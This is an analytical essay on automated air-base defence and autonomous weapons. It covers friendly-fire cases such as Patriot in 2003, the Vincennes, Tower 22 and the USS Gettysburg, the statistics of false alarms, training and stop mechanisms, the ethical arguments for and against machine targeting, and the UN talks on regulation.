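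The panel also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. At least eight of the nine engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did too, and none of the missiles caused any damage. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This restriction had its own risks because, as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get that approval. No more missiles came, so the coalition never found out what harm the delay would have done.

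### Trust, boredom and lost skill

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its record justifies. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes how the Army encouraged it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this, and the Patriot community's culture stressed "trusting the system without question". An operator who has never heard of the software's mistakes has no good reason to doubt it, so much of the fault lies with the people who knew about them.

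*A Stable Nuclear Future*, a paper on automation and nuclear weapons (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), explains that software built on fixed rules often works well in predictable settings and badly in new ones. A supervisor may therefore see the software work correctly for months, then have to catch an error in a situation that neither the programmers nor the trainers foresaw.

Long, quiet watches make this harder. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the 2003 accidents, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to watch closely for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Automation makes the problem worse by giving crews less to do. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice it and need time to work out what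 is happening, and a base under attack may not have that time.

People also lose skills they don't use. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Over the same period, according to Hawley, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training, even though automation often increases the need for training. Supervisors have to know how the software reaches its conclusions as well as how to defend the base.

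The Army board that investigated the 2003 accidents called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Air Force has since given its trial point defence units about three weeks of training. Their drone defences may be simpler than Patriot, but some of these airmen will have to tell hostile drones from friendly aircraft.

After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the software's labels and added more oversight before each shot. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show how often a well-trained crew would catch a mistake. He had also warned the Army about these problems in 1992, which gives him a personal interest in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised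 how the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

### When the sensors were right

On July 3, 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar and computers, part of the Aegis combat system, had tracked the airliner correctly. It was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The captain ordered two missiles fired when the airliner was about nine miles away.

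Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, repeated the ship's error in his first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with the investigation's findings. Crowe had described a plane diving from 7,000 to 9,000 feet at more than 500 mph. Investigators found that it was at 10,000 feet, climbing, and flying at 400 to 475 mph.

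Time reported that the blame fell on the sailors, not on Aegis, which had worried Navy leaders for weeks. The sailors were in combat and under great stress. But designers of a warship's displays should expect such stress, so a display that a crew can misread this badly under it is partly a design problem. The accident also doesn't prove that a fully automatic system would not have shot down the airliner. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly, but height alone doesn't show whether an aircraft is hostile.

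Three US soldiers died after a different failure at Tower 22, a small outpost in Jordan, on January 28, 2024. According to a Washington Post account of the Army's investigation, carried in Stars and Stripes (2025), an intelligence report warned about 90 minutes before the attack that militias were discussing a strike in the area. At 5:31 a.m. the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and their best camera were following a friendly drone that was coming in to land. Nobody treated the object as a threat or told people to take cover, and four minutes later it hit the living quarters. More than 70 people were injured.

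Investigators blamed the control room's leaders and crew, but they also found exhaustion, poor drills and confusion about who could decide what. The radar didn't identify which objects were drones. Some soldiers reported seeing two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. Higher headquarters had earlier refused the outpost a better radar and a system that could shoot down drones.

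Better automation might have saved lives at Tower 22 even without authority to fire. Software that flagged the track and sounded a siren would have given people up to four minutes to reach a bunker. A base can accept far more errors from an automatic siren than from an automatic gun, because a false alarm only disturbs people's sleep, while a mistaken shot could destroy the friendly drone or cause worse harm. If the siren sounds every night, though, people will start to ignore it.

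Afterwards, the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight. Shorter shifts should help people stay alert, but covering one post for 24 hours now takes three people instead of two.

### Recent friendly fire

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. According to the Navy's investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. They believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. They also believed the friend-or-foe system and the data link between ships and jets were working, but both systems had been failing for weeks.

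Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A stop procedure that takes five minutes is too slow to protect an aircraft from a missile already in flight. The U.S. Navy attributed the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people there did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

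Two episodes in the 2026 war with Iran also involved mistaken targeting, but the published findings do not blame automation for either. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026) reports that US Central Command at first attributed the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March to Kuwaiti air defences, which could have meant an automated missile battery. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reports that a preliminary inquiry instead pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, who fired three missiles by mistake. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counts all three as losses to friendly fire. No final findings on the cause appear to be public.

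On December 4, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command is still investigating and hasn't explained whether a weapon hit the jet or what role software played.

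If the preliminary account of the F-15Es is right, a trained pilot chose to fire on the wrong aircraft three times. Keeping a person in charge of each shot therefore doesn't always prevent friendly fire. Comparing people and software fairly would require their error rates on the same tracks, which none of these investigations provides.

### Rare enemies and false alarms

Even accurate software raises many false alarms when enemies are rare, as at a base gate. Suppose a base tracks 1,000 objects and 10 are hostile. The software flags 99 percent of the hostile ones, or 9.9 on average. It also flags 1 percent of the other 990, which is another 9.9. The base gets about 20 alarms, and half are false.

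The table shows how the result changes with the share of hostile tracks, using the same software each time.

| Hostile tracks out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |

A supervisor should therefore doubt most alarms on a quiet night but believe nearly all of them during a raid. This supports using automatic fire only during an attack. If 90 drones approach a base while 10 friendly aircraft are in the air, the software would flag about 89 of the drones, and it would wrongly flag a friendly aircraft about once in every ten such raids.

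Those figures assume that the software makes mistakes at the same rate during a raid, which is optimistic. Friendly aircraft may return damaged, with broken transponders, or take off in a hurry on unusual routes. If the software wrongly flagged 10 percent of them under those conditions, it would flag one in every raid. The number of friendly aircraft in danger depends on how many are flying and how often the software wrongly flags them, so a larger attack doesn't make them any safer.

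Patriot's record in 2003 was far better than that of the software in this example. A 1 percent error rate across 41,000 flights would have meant 410 false alarms. Patriot batteries hit only two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights, so the risk to a pilot on any one flight was tiny. But US batteries made only 11 engagements in all, so an operator about to fire had an 18 percent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft.

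A supervisor can improve these odds by using separate evidence. In the case of 10 hostile tracks in 1,000, if the supervisor checks the flight schedule, a camera and the control tower, and rejects nine out of ten false alarms, the base would shoot at one friendly object instead of 10. The base would still shoot at 10 if the supervisor only reread the software's label.

Even a separate check can fail because of what the person making it expects. The Gettysburg's crew thought that no friendly aircraft were still flying, so they had little reason to question a hostile label. People also tend to trust a verdict that matches the danger signs around them, as the volunteers in the motorcade experiment did. During a raid, the signs around the operator suggest an attack even when the next track is a friendly jet.

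### Narrowing what the weapon may shoot

Commanders can reduce the damage from poor supervision by limiting which targets the weapon may choose. The British inquiry said Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should match the known threat from Iraq, which might have excluded the Tornado. But with narrow criteria, the software may let through a weapon that nobody expected the enemy to have. Drones pose this risk because attackers can modify them within weeks.

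Limits on where a weapon can fire also help. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, but those procedures didn't account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Landing aircraft need similar protection from a gun beside the runway. A fighter on its final approach flies at roughly the speed of a Shahed, so a speed limit in the software would not separate the two. The base could forbid automatic fire along the approach path, but an attacker who learned of the gap could send drones through it. Investigators thought the militants who attacked Tower 22 might have timed their drone to arrive with the friendly one.

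Time in automatic mode should be limited because the longer a gun stays in it, the more likely it is to fire on a false alarm. A crew could keep the gun in a mode that requires approval, switch to automatic fire when a large raid appears and switch back when it ends. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, because people who intervene too much could slow the defence. The loss of the F/A-18 shows that changing modes can itself be dangerous. The controls should show everyone involved which mode each weapon is in, and an order to prepare a weapon should not also authorise it to fire.

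### Training people to disagree with the software

Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases and learn when to trust the software. He quotes the Defense Science Board's call for confusing scenarios with surprises. Trainers could add friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile to ordinary drills without warning, and count how many of the mistaken attacks the supervisor stops. This would give the Air Force a measure of supervision to add to its measurements of the gun.

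Reliably measuring how often supervisors fail to stop a wrong shot would take many drills. If a supervisor stops 20 wrong shots out of 20, the Air Force can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 14 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 cases with no failures. Crews could reach that number in a simulator, although they might be more alert there than on a real watch at four in the morning.

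Frequent practice targets would also reduce boredom, because the operator would have something to find on most nights. But hands-on experience takes time to build, and Hawley complains that the Army moves Patriot crews to other jobs before they become fully proficient. The Air Force's new career field could avoid this if it keeps people in base defence for several tours.

### A label for aircraft with people in them

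Houston Cantwell, the retired Air Force general who wrote the Mitchell Institute paper on drones, proposed labeling each track as crewed or uncrewed so that commanders could fire sooner at objects with nobody aboard. He expects stricter oversight when lives are at stake.

The label would be fairly easy to assign to the smallest drones, because a three-pound quadcopter is too small to carry a person, but much harder to assign to large or fast objects. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Before a Patriot battery hit the F/A-18, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Gettysburg's crew thought they were shooting at a cruise missile. In all three cases, the operators already believed that their target had nobody aboard. A label drawn from the same faulty data would have made them more confident and would not have prevented the shootdowns.

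To be useful, the label needs its own evidence, such as a camera image, the object's size or a confirmed launch site. It should default to "crewed" when that evidence is missing. This default would slow the response to some real missiles, so commanders might want a different one for a track plainly falling from the edge of space. The label by itself would not have saved the Iranian airliner, since the Vincennes' crew thought it was a crewed fighter. But a rule requiring more checks for crewed aircraft might have made them look at its altitude again.

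### A stop that works in time

A stop button is more useful on some weapons than on others. An interceptor drone flying at 200 mph towards a Shahed three miles away takes about 30 seconds to reach it. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to spot a mistake can still call the interceptor off, if it has a working radio link and accepts an abort command. Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight, but they have less time and must first realise that something is wrong.

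A supervisor has almost no time to stop a gun after it starts firing. C-RAM fires 75 rounds a second, so a supervisor who takes one second to react stops it only after 75 rounds have left the barrels. Intervention is therefore most useful before the first shot. The software could announce its target and wait five seconds for an objection. That isn't long enough for a careful check, but the supervisor might notice that the target is a helicopter in radio contact with the control tower.

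In those five seconds, a Shahed would come about 350 metres closer, which would matter little if the base first saw it three miles away. A hypersonic missile would cover at least 7 kilometres, so a base that waited might not have time for a second shot. Commanders could therefore require a pause for drones and waive it for the fastest missiles, if the software can tell a missile from a jet better than Patriot's did in 2003.

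## Is it right to let a machine decide to use force?

The moral case for letting a machine choose its own targets is fairly strong for a gun that shoots down drones and weak for a sentry gun that fires on people. Most objections to autonomous weapons concern killing people, and a drone has nobody aboard. Some objections still apply to the anti-drone gun, because it can hit a crewed aircraft by mistake, or wreckage from a drone it shoots down can fall on someone below.

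Two imagined weapons make the arguments easier to test. The first, a drone gun, stands beside a runway at an overseas base in wartime. Its crew switches it to automatic fire when a raid begins, and a supervisor can stop it. The second, a sentry, is a gun on a post that fires without a guard's approval at people who cross a line inside the fence. The Air Force has not announced plans for such a sentry.

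### Telling targets from everyone else

The law of war's rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Critics argue that machines lack the understanding of context that both rules require, and that nobody may use a weapon that can't follow the rules. If both claims are true, no machine should pick its own targets.

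In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, illustrates the problem with a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. A thief who wants the weapons for personal gain is still legally protected from attack as a civilian, but one who is stealing them for the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. Both would look the same on camera. US rules for guards complicate the example, because they may allow deadly force to keep dangerous weapons from any thief, but only as a last resort.

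Surrender is just as hard to recognise. A soldier laying down a rifle may move much like one about to fire it. Countries disagree even about what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that a computer may mistake an unconscious soldier, whom nobody may attack, for one lying in ambush.

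Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, credits the roboticist Noel Sharkey with dividing proportionality into an easier and a harder problem. Software might work out which munition would kill the fewest children near a school, but deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack there is much harder. Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies in *Trust or Bust* and concluded that there was no practical way for software to imitate that judgement. The studies date from 2013 to 2023, so their criticisms of poor object recognition may be out of date, but better recognition would not settle how many deaths a military gain is worth.

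The best reply is that a weapon doesn't need to understand every context if its users restrict it to a simple one. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts this. He thinks machines can already tell military from civilian objects reliably in some settings, such as air combat and firing back at artillery, and might eventually do so better than people.

This reply works for the drone gun. Its commander can judge proportionality before the raid by working out where shells and wreckage would land and limiting the gun's arc of fire. Its targets are drones, so it doesn't have to recognize an attempt to surrender. The sentry's setting is more complicated, because the people inside a fence may include thieves, lost contractors and wounded attackers. The argument from distinction and proportionality therefore succeeds against the sentry but mostly fails against the gun.

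### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The best-known philosophical objection comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. It concerns a weapon that chooses targets in ways its makers can't fully predict, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly take the blame if they warned buyers of the weapon's limits, or if it learned to do something they could not foresee.
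3. The commander can't fairly take the blame for choices that the commander did not control.
4. The machine can't take the blame, because punishment means nothing to something that can't suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do.

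Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. Most people would readily hold him responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a weapon to a person or machine that isn't competent to use it.

Others have suggested ways to assign the blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that people in the military chain of command can share it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That would answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the person would have agreed to take the blame. But a general who accepted responsibility for the sentries at every base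 might have little idea what any of them would do.

Simpson and Müller admit that a weapon that people design, approve and use properly could still kill an innocent person without anyone being at fault. They compare this to a bridge destroyed by a flood expected once in 300 years. If the engineer built the bridge to the required standard, an official inspected it and drivers obeyed the weight limit, nobody may be to blame. They would accept such deaths only if the weapon puts non-combatants at less risk than human forces would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

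Sparrow did not direct his argument at weapons like the drone gun. He wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that go astray. His 2016 definition excludes Phalanx, the naval gun from which engineers developed C-RAM, because it follows rules that its users can understand. His argument would apply more strongly to the drone gun if its software learned to recognise targets from examples.

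The sentry's software would probably have to learn from examples what a hostile person looks like, so its engineers could not be certain how it would treat the next visitor. This is the sort of weapon Sparrow had in mind. But Simpson and Müller's reply is persuasive here, because a commander who knows this and switches the sentry on anyway is to blame for the result, which is still a reason not to use it.

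Requiring a guard to approve each shot wouldn't fully solve the problem. Sparrow pointed out that a fighter pilot may rely on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe, so the software has made part of the decision before the pilot acts. The same is true for an operator at a base who sees only the software's label.

### Being killed by a machine

Many critics would object to an autonomous sentry even if it never made a mistake. They think a killing can respect the victim only if a person has considered that victim's life. A machine can't do this, so in their view it wrongs the people it kills, even when they are lawful targets.

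In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, makes this argument from human rights law. He thought that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object and leaves no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Sharkey explains that he also thought it harms the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. The ICRC's blog article *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him calling force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". This is relevant to air bases because guarding a gate in peacetime is much closer to law enforcement than to battle.

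Some opponents of autonomous weapons want to rely mainly on this kind of argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out that better technology could one day answer the objection that machines can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. That objection also seems to imply that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as they spare civilians.

Sparrow based his version of the argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons. If a robot does the killing, nobody is treating the victim as a person. But Sparrow found a weakness in this argument. If the robot is only a tool with which a commander kills, the commander still has a relationship with the victim, however distant. Whether using the tool is disrespectful then depends largely on convention, much as it does with the treatment of dead bodies. Sparrow thinks such conventions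 matter enough to justify a ban.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a published reply, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, since artillery crews often don't know whom their shells will kill. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that a machine meets the basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. Sharkey supports a ban but thinks campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons violate dignity too.

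At a gate, the argument also has a practical basis that doesn't depend on any theory of dignity. A human guard can change their mind when someone pleads, explains or bursts into tears. The automated sentry removes that chance for people who may have done nothing worse than cross a line. The counter-drone gun doesn't raise this problem because its intended targets have no one aboard. If it hits a crewed aircraft, that is a terrible accident, but no one has given a machine the decision to kill the pilot.

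### The same mistake at many bases

Software can repeat one mistake at every base that uses it, so its worst case can be far worse than that of human crews even if its average error rate is the same. Suppose 100 bases each face an unfamiliar but harmless delivery drone, and each human crew has a 1 percent chance of shooting it down. If the crews judge independently, about one base will fire. If all 100 bases use the same software and it has a 1 percent chance of misreading that drone, there is a 99 percent chance that none will fire and a 1 percent chance that all of them will.

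Guns that run the same software can all make the same error, but so can human crews if their training taught them the same bad habit. Engineers can correct every copy of the software after the first error, which is faster than retraining thousands of people. That helps only if the errors don't all happen at once, as they might after a faulty update or during a coordinated attack. An enemy who learned how to deceive one gun could also deceive the others. Bases could reduce the risk from faulty updates by installing each update at a few sites first.

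Critics also worry that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. Sharkey describes concerns that opposing algorithms could interact unpredictably and that leaders might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Cools and Maathuis warn of "first-strike instability", in which a country is tempted to strike first because its weapons are fast and precise and endanger none of its own people.

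These worries mostly concern weapons that can reach the enemy. A gun fixed beside a runway can't be used to invade another country, and it may discourage a surprise attack by making one less likely to succeed. It could still cause a crisis by shooting down a neighbouring country's aircraft, which is a good reason to switch to automatic fire only after an attack has begun. The sentry is riskier in this respect, because if it killed protesters or villagers at an overseas base, the host country might turn against the United States.

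### Would a machine make fewer mistakes?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who often behave badly. He argues that if a machine would harm fewer innocent people than soldiers do, using it could even be a moral duty. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating people.

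A robot doesn't get angry, and it can hold its fire when it is unsure because it doesn't need to protect itself. Arkin also thinks a robot could avoid "scenario fulfillment", which means fitting new information to what one already expects. His example is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The survey is good evidence that people behave badly in war, but it is no evidence that machines would do better. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes his prototype as "baby-steps" that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. Arkin wanted such robots used only in narrow situations and supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards. He also did not expect them to be ready for counterinsurgency, the kind of war in which the Army carried out its survey.

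Some of the advantages Arkin describes don't require autonomy. A guard who controls a robot from a safe room doesn't need to shoot in self-defence either, and is probably less frightened than a guard at the gate. An autonomous sentry should therefore be compared with a remote-controlled gun.

Sparrow rejects Arkin's standard. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this because other soldiers kill three. Simpson and Müller agree that a lower death toll isn't enough, and they look at who bears the risk. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. The table shows two ways to reduce the toll.

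| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |

The last policy saves the most lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons are acceptable only if they don't do this to non-combatants.

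A sentry could easily fail that test. It might make fewer mistakes than guards overall but make most of them with people who don't respond to its warnings because they are deaf, drunk or unable to understand English. To find out, the Air Force would have to measure the error rate for each group, since an average would hide the problem. With the drone gun, the extra risk falls mainly on friendly pilots and on people beneath its line of fire. The gun also protects pilots who live on the base, but a farmer outside the fence may get no benefit from it.

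### The lives of those on the base

Commanders have a duty to protect the people under them. If an attack arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and an automatic gun would stop more of it, more people will die if commanders refuse to use the gun. The deaths at US bases in 2026 show that the danger is real, though not that faster decisions would have prevented them.

This argument depends on its claim that nothing else would work. The ICRC thinks the law may require a commander to use another weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person step in and reduce harm to civilians. Defenders who detect a drone raid early enough have such an alternative. They may not have one against fast missiles or a mass of drones first seen close by, and in those cases the argument for automatic fire is persuasive.

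Even then, the commander can't simply pass the danger on to others. Simpson and Müller reject the view that soldiers may put non-combatants at greater risk to make themselves safer. By their reasoning, saving ten soldiers would not by itself justify using a gun that dropped its shells on a nearby town.

The same duty gives little reason to use the sentry. Against intruders on foot, a base can lock doors, sound an alarm and send armed guards. An automatic barrier would stop a truck bomb more directly than a gun that shoots at people.

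### What "meaningful human control" requires

Many states and campaigners want a rule that every weapon must remain under "meaningful human control", but they don't all mean the same thing by that phrase. The strictest version requires a person to consider each killing. Sharkey reports that the philosopher Peter Asaro wants international law to establish that taking a human life requires an informed human judgement.

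Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, take a more flexible position in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They think people must make all the moral decisions, but can make some of them in advance. A torpedo that homes in on a ship only carries out a decision the crew made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound is a less clear case. An uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making the decision itself. They admit that there is no sharp boundary between these cases.

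The researchers also insist that people need enough time and information to decide. Otherwise a supervisor may take the blame for a badly designed system that they never really controlled. Deciding in advance gives people more time to think but less knowledge of what is happening, so the researchers recommend doing as much as possible beforehand and allowing last-minute changes.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), the ICRC calls for "sufficient human control and judgement". It would ensure this mainly by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and by requiring supervision where feasible.

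The US phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser than "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment before switching a weapon on, while control suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does afterwards. "Meaningful" also implies a minimum, while the Pentagon can decide that very different levels of judgment are "appropriate" for different weapons.

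| Standard | Drone gun in automatic mode | Sentry that fires on people |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges each killing (Asaro) | Allowed, as long as it targets only uncrewed objects | Ruled out |
| People make all moral decisions (van Diggelen and colleagues) | Allowed if the crew define its targets narrowly enough | Probably ruled out, because the software has to interpret behaviour |
| Sufficient control and judgement (ICRC) | Allowed within strict limits | Banned |
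| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | Allowed, without senior review if supervised during a raid | Possible with senior approval |

The difference in wording matters mainly for the sentry, which only the US standard might allow. With the gun, a commander who studies the airspace, limits the arc of fire and keeps a supervisor at the controls would probably satisfy all four standards.

### Why critics accept guns that shoot at objects

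The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow the rest under the following restrictions:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.
- Their users must limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they can attack.
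- They may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise them and switch them off, as far as this is feasible. If it isn't, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

This allows static defence because the crew can judge the target in advance. An enemy missile remains a lawful target from the time the crew switch the gun on until it fires, whereas a person can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being too badly hurt to fight. Armed forces also have years of experience with such guns, which are usually fixed in place and watched by a person.

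Earlier treaties also treated weapons meant for people differently from weapons meant for objects. In 1997 most countries banned mines that a person sets off, but not mines meant for vehicles. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC thinks such bans work best before anyone has fielded the weapon, because no army then has to give it up.

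The ICRC's proposal is stricter than the Pentagon's exemption for bases under attack. A Shahed is military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably military only because of how it is used. The ICRC gives the similar example of trucks that soldiers have taken over, which look just like trucks full of fleeing civilians. Read strictly, its rule would stop a gun from choosing quadcopters as targets by itself, even though they may give a base the least warning. Negotiators could reasonably make an exception for closed airspace in wartime, where harmless quadcopters are unlikely.

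Two other conditions could rule out real base defences. Many air bases have civilian workers or stand near towns. The ICRC also expects weapons that use machine learning to be unpredictable, and much drone-recognition software probably relies on it. The ICRC is most worried about software that keeps learning after the weapon is switched on, so software that stays fixed after testing might be acceptable.

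Limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects doesn't prevent them from killing people, either. A fighter jet is military by nature, so the ICRC's rule would let a machine select it as a target with a pilot inside. The dignity objection to autonomous weapons applies there too. A gun restricted to uncrewed objects avoids this problem, so it is easier to justify than one that fires at any military object.

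The ICRC's paper addresses armed conflict but not law enforcement, so a treaty based on it might not cover an autonomous sentry at a gate in peacetime, where killing the wrong person is most likely.

### Does defence lead to attack?

Some people don't object to the drone gun itself but fear that armed forces, once used to machines that choose targets in defence, may find it natural to use them in attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that limits on where and against what these weapons may be used are loosening. The paper's 2025 edition gives the example of "offensive" loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

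Reusing software from a base's guns to choose targets for an attack weapon would suggest that defensive weapons had led to autonomous attack weapons. So would officials citing the good record of defensive guns when they relaxed the rules for attack. It would also help to know whether countries that adopted automatic defences early adopted autonomous attack weapons sooner than similar countries did. All of this would be stronger evidence than a growing number of attack weapons, which would not prove the link.

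The trend has another possible explanation. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that militaries would come under pressure to remove human oversight because combat was getting faster, enemies could jam radio links and rivals might remove oversight first. Those pressures apply to attack as well as defence, so both could become more autonomous without one causing the other.

Work on autonomous attack weapons is also fairly old. Sparrow described a US Air Force project of the time, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. This small munition was meant to search about 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and attack them by itself. The Air Force did not need to get used to automatic base defence before considering such a weapon.

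US policy partly supports the worry. Speed is the main argument for automatic base defence, and the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine applies the same reasoning to war in general. But Directive 3000.09 still requires senior review of attack weapons that choose their own targets.

Other evidence suggests that countries can automate some uses of force without letting machines decide to attack people. C-RAM has protected bases since the Iraq war, and there is no public sign that US forces have let it choose people as targets. The maker of the South Korean Super aEgis II sentry gun says buyers asked for more human control than the original design had. The countries that banned anti-personnel mines kept the right to use anti-vehicle mines.

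The risk probably depends on the type of weapon. A fixed gun is of little use for attacking another country. An interceptor drone can travel, and the software it uses to find and chase other drones might, with some changes, guide it to a truck. The swarm that the Air Force wants to release from cargo aircraft could be adapted even more easily. Such a change should trigger a new review under the directive, but the public might not learn of the change until after an attack.

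## Who is setting the limits on autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon still sets most of the limits on its own autonomous weapons, through Directive 3000.09 and commanders' orders. In 2026, governments at the UN, members of Congress and an AI company that supplied the Pentagon all tried to add their own limits. So far none has succeeded. The governments agreed to two more years of work, Congress has not finished its bill, and an appeals court ruled against the company.

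### Thirteen years of talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A five-day review conference in Geneva ended early on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to continue the talks for another two years. Government experts will develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The talks could still produce a binding protocol, a voluntary code or no instrument at all.

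The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The change is partly symbolic, because experts who draft a text together are in effect negotiating. But a government that opposes binding rules can now take part without conceding that the work should lead to a treaty.

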